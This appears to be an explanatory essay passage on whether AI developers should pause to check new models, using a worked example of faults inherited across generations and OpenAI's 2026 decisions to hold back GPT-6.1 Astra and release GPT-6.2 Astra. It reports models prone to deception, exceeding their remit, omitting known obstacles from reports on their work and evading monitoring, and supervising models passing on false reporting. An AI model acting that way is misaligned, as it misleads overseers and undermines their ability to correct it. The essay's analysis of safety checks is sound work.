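Restoring an old version takes little work only while little depends on the new one. Suppose each new AI system takes three months to build and another month to check thoroughly. A developer that skips the check saves a month per generation. But suppose one system has a fault that its successors inherit, and the developer notices only after building four generations with the fault. Redoing those generations from the last good version would take twelve months.

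On these figures, skipping the check saves time on average only if the check would have caught a fault of this kind in fewer than about one generation in twelve. If the developer always noticed the fault after a single generation, the limit would be one in three. The loss could be less than twelve months, because the developer would still have the ideas from the lost generations and might be able to remove the fault by retraining. It could be more if the fault has damaged the tests, since the developer would first have to find out which earlier results to trust.

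AI systems can inherit faults when older models write training data for newer ones or judge their answers, and faults have more ways to spread as AI does more of this work. Axios reports that other models played a significant part in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for OpenAI. If a supervising model tended to overlook a certain kind of false report, for example, the new model might learn to make such reports. Axios does not report that anything like this happened.

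A developer could follow the decision rule carefully and still check too little, because it will also tend to underestimate the risk from these faults. It estimates p largely from faults it has found in the past, so the estimate leaves out the ones nobody has noticed and is too low. But the month it saves by skipping a check is obvious immediately.

### Checking for capability and for safety

So far, "fault" has meant anything that makes a change a mistake. For AI models, it helps to separate whether a change makes the model more capable from whether it leaves the model safe to use, because a model can pass a check for one and fail a check for the other.

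Competition gives developers a more direct reason to check capability than safety. Customers soon notice if a new model writes worse code than a rival's, and a developer that builds on a useless change wastes its own computing. The harm from an unsafe model may come much later or fall on people who never used it. If a safety failure would cost the developer $1 million and everyone else $9 million, a developer that counts only its own losses will set L at a tenth of its full value and stop checking too early. Lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation can make the developer bear more of the cost.

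Developers also worry that rivals will not wait. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbade the company from releasing models above a certain level of dangerous capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) noted that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has since proposed shared safety checks, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build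 more capable AI* (2026).

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI voluntarily held back several times in 2026. In August it disclosed that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Then on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) says people had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.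 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI therefore seems to have given up a gain in capability because of a safety check.

News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 or cancelled it. Associated Press called it a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) said that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which gives its safety results, is dated 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in mid-October, customers waited about a month longer for a better model. OpenAI wrote that same month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

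The later release does not show that OpenAI solved the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the highlights of the system card, which compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra and not with the shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading one kind of monitoring. OpenAI knew about these faults when it released the model. They are a concern in a model that might help to build its successors, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

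Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that each of the company's methods has limitations. A developer may therefore wait for a check and still not learn everything it needs to know.

One decision also doesn't show what OpenAI would do under more pressure. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, so OpenAI already had a strong product and probably lost less by waiting than it would have with an older one. Governments can make or influence such decisions too. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Jackson praises OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not be the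 one to make it.

Holding back a release slows self-improvement less than stopping research does. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from customers did not by itself prevent OpenAI from using it to write code or design experiments. The training pauses are better evidence that safety work can delay self-improvement. The two-week pause and the one from 20 September to 1 October lasted about three and a half weeks in total, though neither stopped all of OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more regular check, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company aspires for this documentation to eventually become a full argument, backed by evidence, that the training is safe.
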